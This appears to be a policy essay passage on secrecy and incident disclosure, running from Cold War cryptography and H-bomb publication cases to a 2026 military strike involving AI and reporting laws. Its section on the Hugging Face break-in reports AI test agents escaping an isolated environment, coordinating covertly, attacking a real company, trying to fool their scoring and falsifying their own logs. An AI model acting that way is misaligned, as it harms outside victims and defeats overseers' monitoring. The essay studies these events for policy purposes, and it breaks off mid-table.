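Inman also wanted a law, and *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) describes the NSA's two proposals, one for review before publication and the other for criminal penalties afterwards. Either would have made it a crime to publish certain cryptographic work without the agency's permission. The test was whether publication was "likely to have a discernible adverse impact on the national security", which could have covered a great deal of research. The Justice Department had already concluded in May 1978 that it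 was unconstitutional to use the arms-export rules to stop scientists from publishing their own ideas. Corrigan-Gibbs reports that, according to the NSA's own history, the bill was "dead on arrival" for political reasons. Hellman doubted that any such law could work, because researchers would give a hundred talks before they submitted a paper.

The NSA also tried to influence research grants. In 1980 it told the National Science Foundation that publishing the likely results of projects by Adleman and Rivest would seriously harm national security, and it invited both men to apply to the NSA for support instead. The foundation funded them anyway. It had earlier funded some of the work that led to RSA, after the NSA reviewed Rivest's application and did not object. According to the agency's history, his proposal was "so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". To stop dangerous research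 at the funding stage, a government has to recognise the danger before the researchers have discovered anything.

Inman's remaining option was voluntary cooperation. At his request, the American Council on Education convened a group of mathematicians, computer scientists and university administrators, along with the NSA's general counsel. In 1981 the group recommended a trial scheme. Authors would send cryptography papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would return them promptly with any proposed changes and, as far as it could, an explanation. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, three of them chosen by the President's science adviser. Authors and journals could still ignore the agency's advice. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he feared the scheme would lead to a compulsory one.

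Accounts conflict on how much researchers used the scheme. Wallerstein counted about 46 papers submitted by 1982, which would be a large share of a field that published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA had concerns about two, and in both cases the parties reached an agreement. Pierce, relying on a journalist's book, wrote that researchers had "all but officially ignored" the scheme. Wallerstein's count is better evidence than a general impression, but MIT was already sending all its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to colleagues for comment, so some of the 46 may be papers the agency would have seen anyway. The National Research Council found in 1996 that the scheme was still in effect, had led to only a few requests for changes, and had done no apparent lasting harm to research. Inman recalled that it was used for about a decade and then "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography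 multiplied.

The scheme suited a small field in which a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew one another, dealt with one agency that understood their work. Wallerstein doubted that the scheme would succeed in other sciences, and the NSA worried that a single "blockbuster" paper could slip through.

Inman later changed his mind about the dispute. Foreign governments had adopted the new ciphers more slowly than he had feared, so the NSA lost less than it had expected. Thieves had also stolen parts of the designs for the F-35 fighter jet, which he took as evidence that poor encryption and computer security outside government could badly damage the country. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that he would now ask how quickly the researchers could make their systems available.

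### *United States v. Progressive*

The government had a much stronger legal basis for suppressing an article on the hydrogen bomb, the "born secret" doctrine. In early 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, was preparing to publish an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance. Morland explained the basic principle of the bomb, in which radiation from an atomic explosion compresses a separate supply of fusion fuel. Officials offered to rewrite the article without the secret parts. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, the editor, Erwin Knoll, replied that he was "incredulous" that someone with Morland's limited background could have uncovered such an important secret so easily.

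The magazine refused the offer, and on 9 March Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication (Warren, 1979, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*). Later that month he replaced this with a longer-lasting injunction. He accepted that the article was no do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country to build a hydrogen bomb sooner. Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"* reports his reasoning that wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe freedom of the press, but wrongly ruling against the government could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation". On that reasoning a judge would almost always side with the government, however unlikely the catastrophe.

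The secret was already becoming public in other ways. In a speech recorded by MPR (1979), Knoll described a reporter for the *Milwaukee Sentinel* who had written an article on thermonuclear weapons after a week in public libraries. The court's order prevented Knoll from saying whether the article was accurate, but the magazine's lawyers submitted the article as evidence. A researcher for the defence also found weapons reports, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote a letter containing much of the information in Morland's article. A newspaper in Madison printed the letter on 16 September, and the government dropped the case the next day. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*.

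The injunction had delayed publication by six months. The government may also have done some damage by suing, because the lawsuit confirmed to foreign readers that Morland had got something important right. There is no public evidence that the article helped any country to build a hydrogen bomb. A country would first need a working atomic bomb and a large engineering programme, and the article supplied neither. Officials still had reason for concern, since even a correct general principle can save a weapons programme from years of work on bad designs.

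### The bird-flu papers of 2011–12

By early 2012, health authorities knew of about 600 people who had caught H5N1 bird flu, and more than half of them had died. The virus rarely passed from one person to another. Two teams with US government funding studied whether it could change to spread more easily, using ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam altered an H5N1 virus from Indonesia and passed it from ferret to ferret until it spread through the air. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, combined a gene from a Vietnamese H5N1 virus with genes from the 2009 pandemic strain, and his virus also spread between ferrets. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

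In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government on research that others could misuse, recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the mutations and methods. It feared that somebody would copy the work and start a pandemic, on purpose or by accident. The board could not compel anyone to follow its advice, but the journals were willing to consider cuts if the government found a way to give the details to scientists who needed them. In January 2012 leading flu researchers voluntarily paused this kind of experiment. They planned to stop for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

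At a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in Geneva in February 2012, participants, mostly flu experts, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. They thought that a system for sharing the details confidentially would take too long to build, that nobody could agree quickly on who should have access, and that nobody could keep the information secret once many laboratories had it.

Redaction would have hurt countries with outbreaks the most. Their laboratories were collecting viruses from poultry and patients, but could not check them for dangerous mutations without knowing which ones to look for. Redaction also raised a question of fairness. Indonesia had stopped sharing flu samples with the WHO in 2007, complaining that foreign companies used them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Governments did not agree on new terms for sharing until May 2011. If the United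 States had then withheld the results of research on an Indonesian virus from Indonesian scientists, Indonesia would have had good reason to stop sharing again.

This objection was strong in principle, but its practical importance is less certain. Many affected countries sequenced few viruses, often months after collecting them, so a warning based on mutations might have come too late. Viruses could also become transmissible through other mutations. Still, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later included the findings in a list of genetic changes for laboratories to check.

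The advisory board reversed itself on 30 March, backing full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper unanimously and of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The authors had made clear that the viruses were less deadly than early reports had suggested, and that no ferret had died after catching Fouchier's virus through the air. The board also heard more about the benefits for surveillance, and received a classified briefing that outsiders could not assess. One dissenting member, Michael Osterholm, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce this result. The Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence before sending his paper to *Science*, and granted it in April. Both papers were in print by the end of June.

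### What determined how long the secrets lasted

Legal power made surprisingly little difference to how long findings stayed secret. Officials had their strongest law in the *Progressive* case, but it kept the secret for only six months. IBM kept quiet about differential cryptanalysis for 16 years under an understanding with a government agency. The main reason was probably the number of people who could work out each secret for themselves. In 1974 few people outside governments studied how to break modern ciphers, whereas by 1979 anyone with patience and a good library could reconstruct the principle of the hydrogen bomb. In 2026 several AI companies were making rapid progress on the mathematics of encryption, so silence from any one of them could not guarantee a long head start.

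A head start helps defenders only if they need the time and use it. IBM had finished its defence before it published DES, so a delay did not harm the standard's users. GCHQ could have used public-key cryptography for years but apparently did little with it. In the bird-flu case, a few months of secrecy would have been too short to develop and distribute a vaccine, and a longer silence would have hindered the laboratories watching for the virus.

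The case for withholding a finding is strongest when defenders can act without the details. Banks could install DES without knowing what attack it resisted, much as people can install a software update without understanding the flaw it fixes. But NTT's engineers could not strengthen FEAL against an attack they had never heard of, and a laboratory in Jakarta could not search its samples for mutations that an American board had removed from a paper.

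## Accidents in military use: a 1948 bomber crash and the 2026 Minab strike

When a military accident kills people, the armed forces usually hold most of the evidence and also run the investigation. In 1948 a US Air Force bomber crashed and killed three civilian engineers. Their widows sought the accident report in court, but the Supreme Court ruled against them. That ruling still governs when American judges can make the government reveal military secrets. On 28 February 2026 a US missile hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day of a war in which the US military was using AI. By late November the Pentagon had not published its findings. The developer of a model the military was reportedly using had said it did not know whether the model played any part in the strike.

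### The widows' lawsuit

On 6 October 1948, a B-29 bomber left an air base in Georgia to test secret electronic equipment. An engine caught fire during the climb and the plane crashed near the town of Waycross, killing nine of the 13 people on board. The widows of three engineers sued the government for negligence. They asked for the Air Force's accident report and the surviving crew's statements because they knew of no other way to learn the cause, according to the 1951 appeal ruling in *Reynolds v. United States* on vLex.

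In June 1950 a federal judge ordered the Air Force to hand over the documents. The Air Force refused, and its chief lawyer swore that disclosure would seriously hamper national security, flying safety and the development of secret equipment. The judge offered to read the documents privately to check that claim. The Air Force refused again, so he treated its negligence as proved and awarded the widows $225,000 in total.

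The Supreme Court overturned the award by six votes to three in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). The majority saw a reasonable danger that the report would mention the secret equipment. It also thought the widows could manage without the report, because the Air Force had offered to let their lawyers question the surviving crew. None of the judges who ruled on the case had read the report. The widows later settled for $170,000.

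### What the accident report contained

In 2000 the daughter of one of the engineers found the declassified report through a website. It mentioned secret electronic gear but did not describe it. The investigators had found that the Air Force never fitted the heat shields its own orders required to protect against engine fires, and concluded that the plane was not safe to fly. The families blamed the base commander, the mechanics and the crew, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (RCFP).

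The Supreme Court declined the families' request to reopen the case. They then sued in a lower court, alleging that the Air Force had won in 1953 by fraud. The government replied that the families were not qualified to judge what had been sensitive, and that details which looked "trivial" now might have mattered half a century earlier. It also argued that even perjury by its witnesses would not have been fraud on the court, RCFP reported.

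The families lost again in the Third Circuit's *Herring v. US* (2005). The court found no perjury because the Air Force's sworn statements could be read as claiming that the report would reveal something about the B-29 and its mission, but not necessarily that it described the equipment. The judges also put great weight on the finality of old judgments, according to Reason's *The Mother of All Slippery Slopes Defended by "Steep Cliff-Face"*.

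The government's reply that the report was sensitive has some merit. The report named the unit doing the secret work, and the B-29 was the type of plane that had dropped the atomic bombs. But the Soviet Union had already copied the B-29 from planes that landed on its territory in 1944, so missing heat shields were not much of a secret. The Air Force could also have blacked out a few lines and released the rest. Officials may have withheld the whole file out of habit or to hide negligence, and the evidence does not show which. Still, a judge who read the report in 1950 would probably have noticed that the secret equipment had nothing to do with the crash.

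The secrecy deprived the families of money and an explanation. It probably did not endanger other crews, because the Air Force had the report and could repair its own planes. This reasoning applies less to AI, because the organisation best able to correct a fault is often a private company.

### How the state secrets privilege works now

*Reynolds* still sets the basic rules. Only the government can claim the privilege, and the head of the responsible department must personally consider the matter before making a formal claim. The judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that the evidence would expose military secrets. The more a party needs the evidence, the more closely the judge should examine the government's claim. But if the judge is satisfied that a real military secret is at stake, the privilege applies however much the party needs the evidence.

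A judge may read the disputed material in private if the government's explanation is not enough, but should not automatically demand to see it. Judges today often read a classified statement that the other side cannot see, and sometimes the document itself. In 2007, for example, a federal appeals court read a secret document that an Islamic charity said proved the government had wiretapped it, but still upheld the privilege.

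If the claim succeeds, the court excludes the evidence and the case continues without it. But the court may dismiss the case if the plaintiff can no longer prove it, if the defendant loses a valid defence, or if a trial would risk exposing the secret. Secrecy can also hurt defence contractors. In 2011 the Supreme Court considered a dispute between the Navy and two companies over a cancelled stealth aircraft. The companies could not use secret evidence in their defence, so the court left both sides where they had been before the suit.

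Press coverage does not necessarily defeat the state secrets privilege. In 2022 the Supreme Court let the government refuse to confirm that the CIA had run a detention site in Poland, although journalists and a European court had already said so. The government could therefore probably refuse to confirm a model's role in an air strike, even if newspapers had reported it. In 2009 the Justice Department adopted a policy against using the privilege to hide lawbreaking or embarrassment, much like section 1.7's ban on classifying information to hide mistakes. However, plaintiffs cannot enforce the policy in court.

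If the families in Minab sued the US government, a court would probably dismiss the case before the state secrets privilege came up. The law under which the widows of the 1948 crash sued excludes injuries abroad and injuries from combat in wartime. If the families sued a software company instead, the government could join the case and claim the privilege there.

### The strike on the school

The missile strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school killed about 120 children, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Frankel (2026), in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, called it the deadliest reported strike of the war.

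Official statements establish little about the role of AI. The military has confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" in the war and says humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The rest comes from press reports. Newsweek wrote that Maven, a system made by the US software company Palantir, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, and helps officers find and rank targets. It reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's main AI model, at the time.

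The reported cause is a mixture of human and technical failures. The school reportedly stood next to an Iranian naval base and had once been part of it. Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) relayed a CNN report that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that their information on targets was out of date. Press TV belongs to the Iranian state, which has an interest in making the strike look reckless, but Newsweek also described outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. Newsweek's sources said the military had relied too much on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

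These reports are compatible with very different roles for AI. A model might have wrongly identified the building from images. It might have copied an old database entry into a list of targets, in which case the software worked but the data was out of date. Or AI may have had no direct part in choosing this target, but sped up the campaign so much that officers had little time to check each target. The military would fix the first problem by changing the model, the second by updating the database and the third by slowing down. The target file and the system's logs would probably show which occurred, and the Pentagon controls access to both.

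### What the Pentagon has released

The Pentagon started an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The article also cites a CNN report that the military delayed a related review of the intelligence. KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reported that the investigation was in its final stages by 19 June. In July members of Congress demanded the findings, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike.

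In September, Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) cited officials involved in the investigation as saying the US government knew within hours that its own forces were responsible. If so, uncertainty about who fired the missile cannot explain the long silence. But the claim needs confirmation from a source with less at stake.

In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). His first statement describes how the military is supposed to work and is not evidence about this strike. Court records suggest that the second is probably true, though it is also convenient for a company that would not want its product linked to the deaths of children.

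### What a developer can see on a classified network

The most detailed public account of this is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in a lawsuit that Anthropic brought against the Pentagon. Since March 2025 the military has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security work that Anthropic supplies through partner companies. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company has little access to a model once it is in use.

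| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting harmful use | Anthropic's safeguards can detect it as it happens | A safeguard scores requests for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the requests or the scores |
| Stopping harmful use | Safeguards can sometimes step in | The safeguard cannot step in |
| Limits on use | Anthropic's standard policy | Fewer limits, which Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing |
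| Changing the model | Anthropic can replace or withdraw it | Anthropic cannot reach, alter or shut down a deployed model |

The Pentagon and cloud providers test each new model before the military uses it, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. Afterwards, the company depends on what its customers choose to tell it. Anthropic said that, apart from the dispute over limits on use, it had received only positive feedback from government customers about Claude's performance. That may mean that Claude worked well, or that nobody told Anthropic about the failures.

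In a civilian case in 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency. Anthropic learned of the problem and worked with the agency and outside partners to resolve it. By contrast, if Claude Gov repeatedly misread intelligence reports, Anthropic could not notice the pattern or check whether its commercial models had the same weakness.

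Secrecy also limits public reporting. A developer can report misuse or accidents only in the uses it can observe, so a clean record is almost no evidence that military use has been free of them. Anthropic's facilities have a Top Secret clearance, but its cleared staff could not publish a failure they learned of through classified work. Laws on reporting AI incidents do not help where they exclude military systems, as the European Union's AI Act does.

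The military has good reasons not to send its records to a company. A list of requests to Claude could reveal which people and places analysts were studying, and foreign spies already have strong reasons to break into AI companies. After a serious accident, the Pentagon could instead let a few cleared engineers from the developer examine the logs on the classified network and report any fault in the model. This would require the Pentagon and the developer to trust each other, which they did not by the time of the Minab strike.

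### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's terms forbade using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In February 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to make the transition. Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. The missile hit Minab the next day, when the military could still have been using Claude.

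The Pentagon complained, among other things, that Anthropic had asked about a military operation. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the company's leadership had "questioned the use of their technology" during active operations. He later explained that an Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software supplier. The records do not show whether the executive was worried about ethics or about whether Claude could do the job, and Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object. A developer that wanted to know whether its model had contributed to an accident would have to ask similar questions, and other suppliers have now seen that asking can count against them.

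The Pentagon also had a more reasonable worry. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December 2025 that the military call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits, but a commander under attack cannot wait for a company to answer the phone. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies, argues that a supplier's power to withhold or alter important technology is dangerous even if the supplier intends no sabotage. That is a good argument against giving a developer a veto during operations, but it is no reason to keep a fault from the developer afterwards.

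Two courts have reached opposite results under different laws. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and noted that the government had largely dropped its claim that the company could secretly access models already in use. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from doing authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The California court's findings may not resolve his concern, because Anthropic trains every new version even though it cannot access the old ones.

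On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. No decision was known by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it. Neither lawsuit is about whether a developer has a right to learn how the military used its model.

The public has nonetheless learned a good deal from the lawsuits. The government had to produce emails and memoranda, and Anthropic had to explain under oath what it could and could not see. The widows of the men killed in the 1948 crash did not obtain comparable disclosures.

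### The military case for delay

An honest report on the Minab strike might show an enemy how quickly the US military approves a target, which sensors it relies on and how old its data are. If Iran learned that the Americans were using outdated records for a certain kind of site, it could move weapons to places the records marked as harmless. That risk lasts as long as fighting continues or might resume.

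Early findings can also be wrong. After a drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, the top US general called the attack "righteous". Less than three weeks later, the Pentagon admitted that the strike had killed ten civilians, seven of them children. A strike involving AI could take longer to investigate than an ordinary one, because investigators may need to rerun the model on the data it had at the time. Publishing findings too soon could also prejudice the trial of anyone accused of a crime.

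Confidentiality can make witnesses more honest with investigators. The US armed forces often investigate an aircraft accident twice. In the safety investigation, the military promises not to use witnesses' statements to punish them, and keeps those statements private so that people will admit mistakes. In a separate legal investigation, it gathers evidence that it can usually publish. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could withhold confidential statements to safety investigators from public-records requests. The same approach would suit AI accidents, since an officer who had approved a machine's suggestion without checking it would otherwise have good reason to keep quiet.

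These are strong reasons to withhold some details and to take a few months to publish the rest, but weaker reasons to publish nothing. In October 2015 a US aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The US military published a redacted report of more than 3,000 pages within seven months, while the war continued. After the Minab strike, it could have published a short statement on whether AI helped to select the school without revealing any target's location.

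Delay is riskier when others are using the same system. NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025. If the software contributed to the deaths in Minab, allied officers need to know before they rely on it. A confidential warning could reach them without helping Iran. The Pentagon may already have sent one, but the public has no way of knowing.

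## The 2026 Hugging Face break-in and the laws on reporting AI incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the attack within days, and OpenAI admitted responsibility five days later. These disclosures came far sooner than those about the 1957 explosion at Mayak or the missile strike on Minab. Laws on reporting AI incidents had little to do with the speed, since Hugging Face disclosed the attack voluntarily and OpenAI arguably had no legal duty to report anything.

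### From the break-in to the lawsuit

An AI agent is a system that uses a model and software tools to carry out a task with little human direction. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, so it had switched off some of their usual safeguards. The agents in the test were supposed to work separately, without open access to the internet. Many agents with very hard or impossible tasks found a way to leave messages for one another and get online. On 11 July they began breaking into Hugging Face's systems.

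Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. By then it had determined that AI agents had carried out the attack, but did not know whose they were. It had also reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI received an alert about suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

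On 21 July OpenAI (2026) wrote that the agents had been trying to get hold of the test's solutions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, revised this in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. METR also found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The six-week wait for this account was short compared with the years foreign experts waited for a correct account of Chernobyl's control rods.

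METR's three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI decided which dates they could examine and excluded its own response to the incident. It could also remove any non-public information from the report, although METR says that, except where noted, the removals did not affect its conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. METR also admitted that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in had affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

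The report therefore left out most of what OpenAI knew and when, as Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI complained to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI's own account provides some of the missing information: in late May, one of its teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what was happening. The cause seems to have been poor internal communication rather than deliberate secrecy.

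California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued it on 16 November, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes the state's complaint, which alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases of agents escaping its control during tests, although it had made only 27 of them public. These are a plaintiff's allegations, and many of the incidents may have been minor, but if the figures are right, the state's investigation uncovered about three times as many incidents as OpenAI had disclosed. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI company had found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta brought the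 case under general laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, not under California's AI reporting law.

### Why an outside victim mattered

Hugging Face had found the intrusion with its own monitoring, held its own evidence and had no part in OpenAI's test. It also had good reasons to go public, because its users needed to replace passwords and access keys that the attackers might have stolen, and other companies could learn from its experience. When it tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, safeguards that could not tell a defender from an attacker blocked the work. It used a freely downloadable model instead and advised others to have one ready, advice that a confidential report to a government would not have spread.

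But Hugging Face could not explain where the agents had come from, much as Swedish scientists in 1986 could identify a reactor accident but not its cause. Only OpenAI could connect the break-in to its source. OpenAI would probably have discovered the break-in anyway, since the alert on 19 July came from its own network, but it is less certain that it would have told the public.

A second incident gives some reason for doubt. Earlier in 2026 OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and exchanged messages on it for about two months, producing roughly 18,000 posts, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outside researchers exposed this on 4 September. Seetharaman and Satter reported the same day, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept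 quiet. OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for disclosing cases in which its models behave in unintended ways, along with six reports.

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in within two days of its first alert but withheld the wiki takeover for weeks. The most obvious difference is that Hugging Face had noticed the break-in and gone public, while nobody was looking after the wiki. The comparison is imperfect, because the wiki takeover did much less harm and OpenAI was busy with the Hugging Face investigation.

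Some secrecy was useful even in this fairly open case. The agents had escaped through a previously unknown flaw in another supplier's software. OpenAI told the supplier privately and did not name the software in its first public statement, because naming it could have helped attackers find the flaw. It named the software a week later. Meanwhile, outsiders wanted to know more about the rest of the incident. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who wanted far more detail so that others could learn from the case. OpenAI could have described its monitoring failures sooner without revealing the flaw.

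### Was the break-in a "critical safety incident"?

Three state laws require developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents": California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. California's was in force in July 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that all three laws define the term identically. They say the definition arguably did not cover the Hugging Face break-in.

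Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. One covers death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and another covers death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The third covers harm from a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The break-in injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

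The last category covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if three conditions hold together.

1. **The model used deceptive techniques to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.** In July Arnold and Llerena thought this arguable, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. METR's report made the case stronger. The agents had researched how to falsify or delete the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records METR evaluated contained small falsifications. A lawyer could reply that they were trying to fool the test's scoring program, which is neither a control nor a monitor. That reply seems weak, because people investigating the agents would rely on the same records.
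2. **It did so outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour.** OpenAI had designed the test to bring out hacking skills on set targets. It had not set out to see whether agents would deceive it or attack a real company, so this condition is probably met.
3. **The deception showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest to satisfy. Most improvements in AI capabilities increase the risk somewhat, and the limited damage to Hugging Face was a long way from mass injury. On the other hand, OpenAI itself later called the incident a "warning shot" and said that models had reached a level at which a real loss of control was possible.

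By late August, there was a reasonable argument that OpenAI had a duty to report. But on 10 August, an official of California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, had already told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. METR published its evidence of deception 16 days later.

This order of events supports Arnold and Llerena's main criticism. A company may need a full investigation to know whether a model was deceptive or the risk had increased, yet a report is meant to alert officials who might investigate. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced capabilities in dangerous fields or expose security failures. In an emergency, a company could send a brief notice first and the details later.

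Such a rule would bring in many more reports, including some about trivial events, and a small state office might struggle to pick out the serious ones. That seems tolerable when a first notice is short. The day after OpenAI's admission, Fortune (2026) reported that Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had called for mandatory disclosure of security incidents and for international cooperation.

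In August OpenAI, which had opposed an earlier California bill, asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wanted the law to cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face break-in but not an agent's sabotage of its developer's own research, even though such sabotage is much easier to hide because it has no outside victim.

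### Who can read the reports

Under California's *SB 53*, a developer normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. Members of the public can also report one. Arnold and Llerena note that the state laws require reports to include little more than the date and a short summary.

State officials can pass reports on to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. The public cannot obtain the reports, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public-records law. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary that combines the incidents and leaves out the companies' names.

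Developers also submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, through a confidential channel described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The public cannot obtain these summaries either, and they could contain findings about models that nobody outside the company has heard of. Arnold and Llerena complain that some state laws restrict what a state may share from such assessments. An alarming finding could therefore stay with a state agency that lacks both the expertise and the authority to act on it.

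Confidentiality is useful here because a report might describe a flaw that nobody has fixed yet, and a company that expects publication may write as little as it can. SB 53 also leaves the company and any victim free to disclose the incident themselves. But if OpenAI had reported the break-in under SB 53 and Hugging Face had said nothing, a few officials would have had a short summary and the public would have had no account of it.

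### The European duty to report

The European Union's AI Act has a broader duty in some respects. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. As act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains, their providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four outcomes:

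- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

OpenAI has also signed a code of practice that sets a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

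TNW points out a gap in these duties, which begin only when a provider puts a model on the market. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model, and the Act generally excludes testing before a model's release. However, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offered to customers, also copied some private test data from Hugging Face, so the Commission could at least argue that the duty applied.

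OpenAI filed a report with the Commission about the German wiki, but a spokesperson would not say when, and little else about the report is public. The Commission may also have known about other incidents early. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* reports that an official said on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission of incidents before they became public. No other account confirms this. If it is true, the companies disclosed the incidents confidentially, though they stayed confidential only briefly.

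The Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, even by a private company. If a company sells the same system to an army and to hospitals, the Act still covers the civilian use. The exclusion may not cover models, because it refers to AI systems, whereas the duty in Article 55 applies to providers of models. A developer whose commercial model failed in a military system might therefore still have to report the failure to the Commission. No court appears to have decided the point, and governments would surely contest it.

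Article 78 of the Act requires officials to protect confidential information, including trade secrets and information that affects national security. But Article 78(5) lets the Commission and EU member states exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries, provided they have agreed on how to protect it. Arnold and Llerena hope the United States will use this provision, since the AI Office may soon hold reports about American companies that no US agency has received. The exchange is optional, however, and open only to regulators, not the public.

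### The same break-in under a defence contract

Suppose OpenAI had run the same test for a US defence agency under a classified contract, and the agents had broken into a company that designs parts for military aircraft. The table compares how people learned, or could have learned, about the real incident with what would probably happen in this version.

| Source of information | Hugging Face break-in | Defence version |
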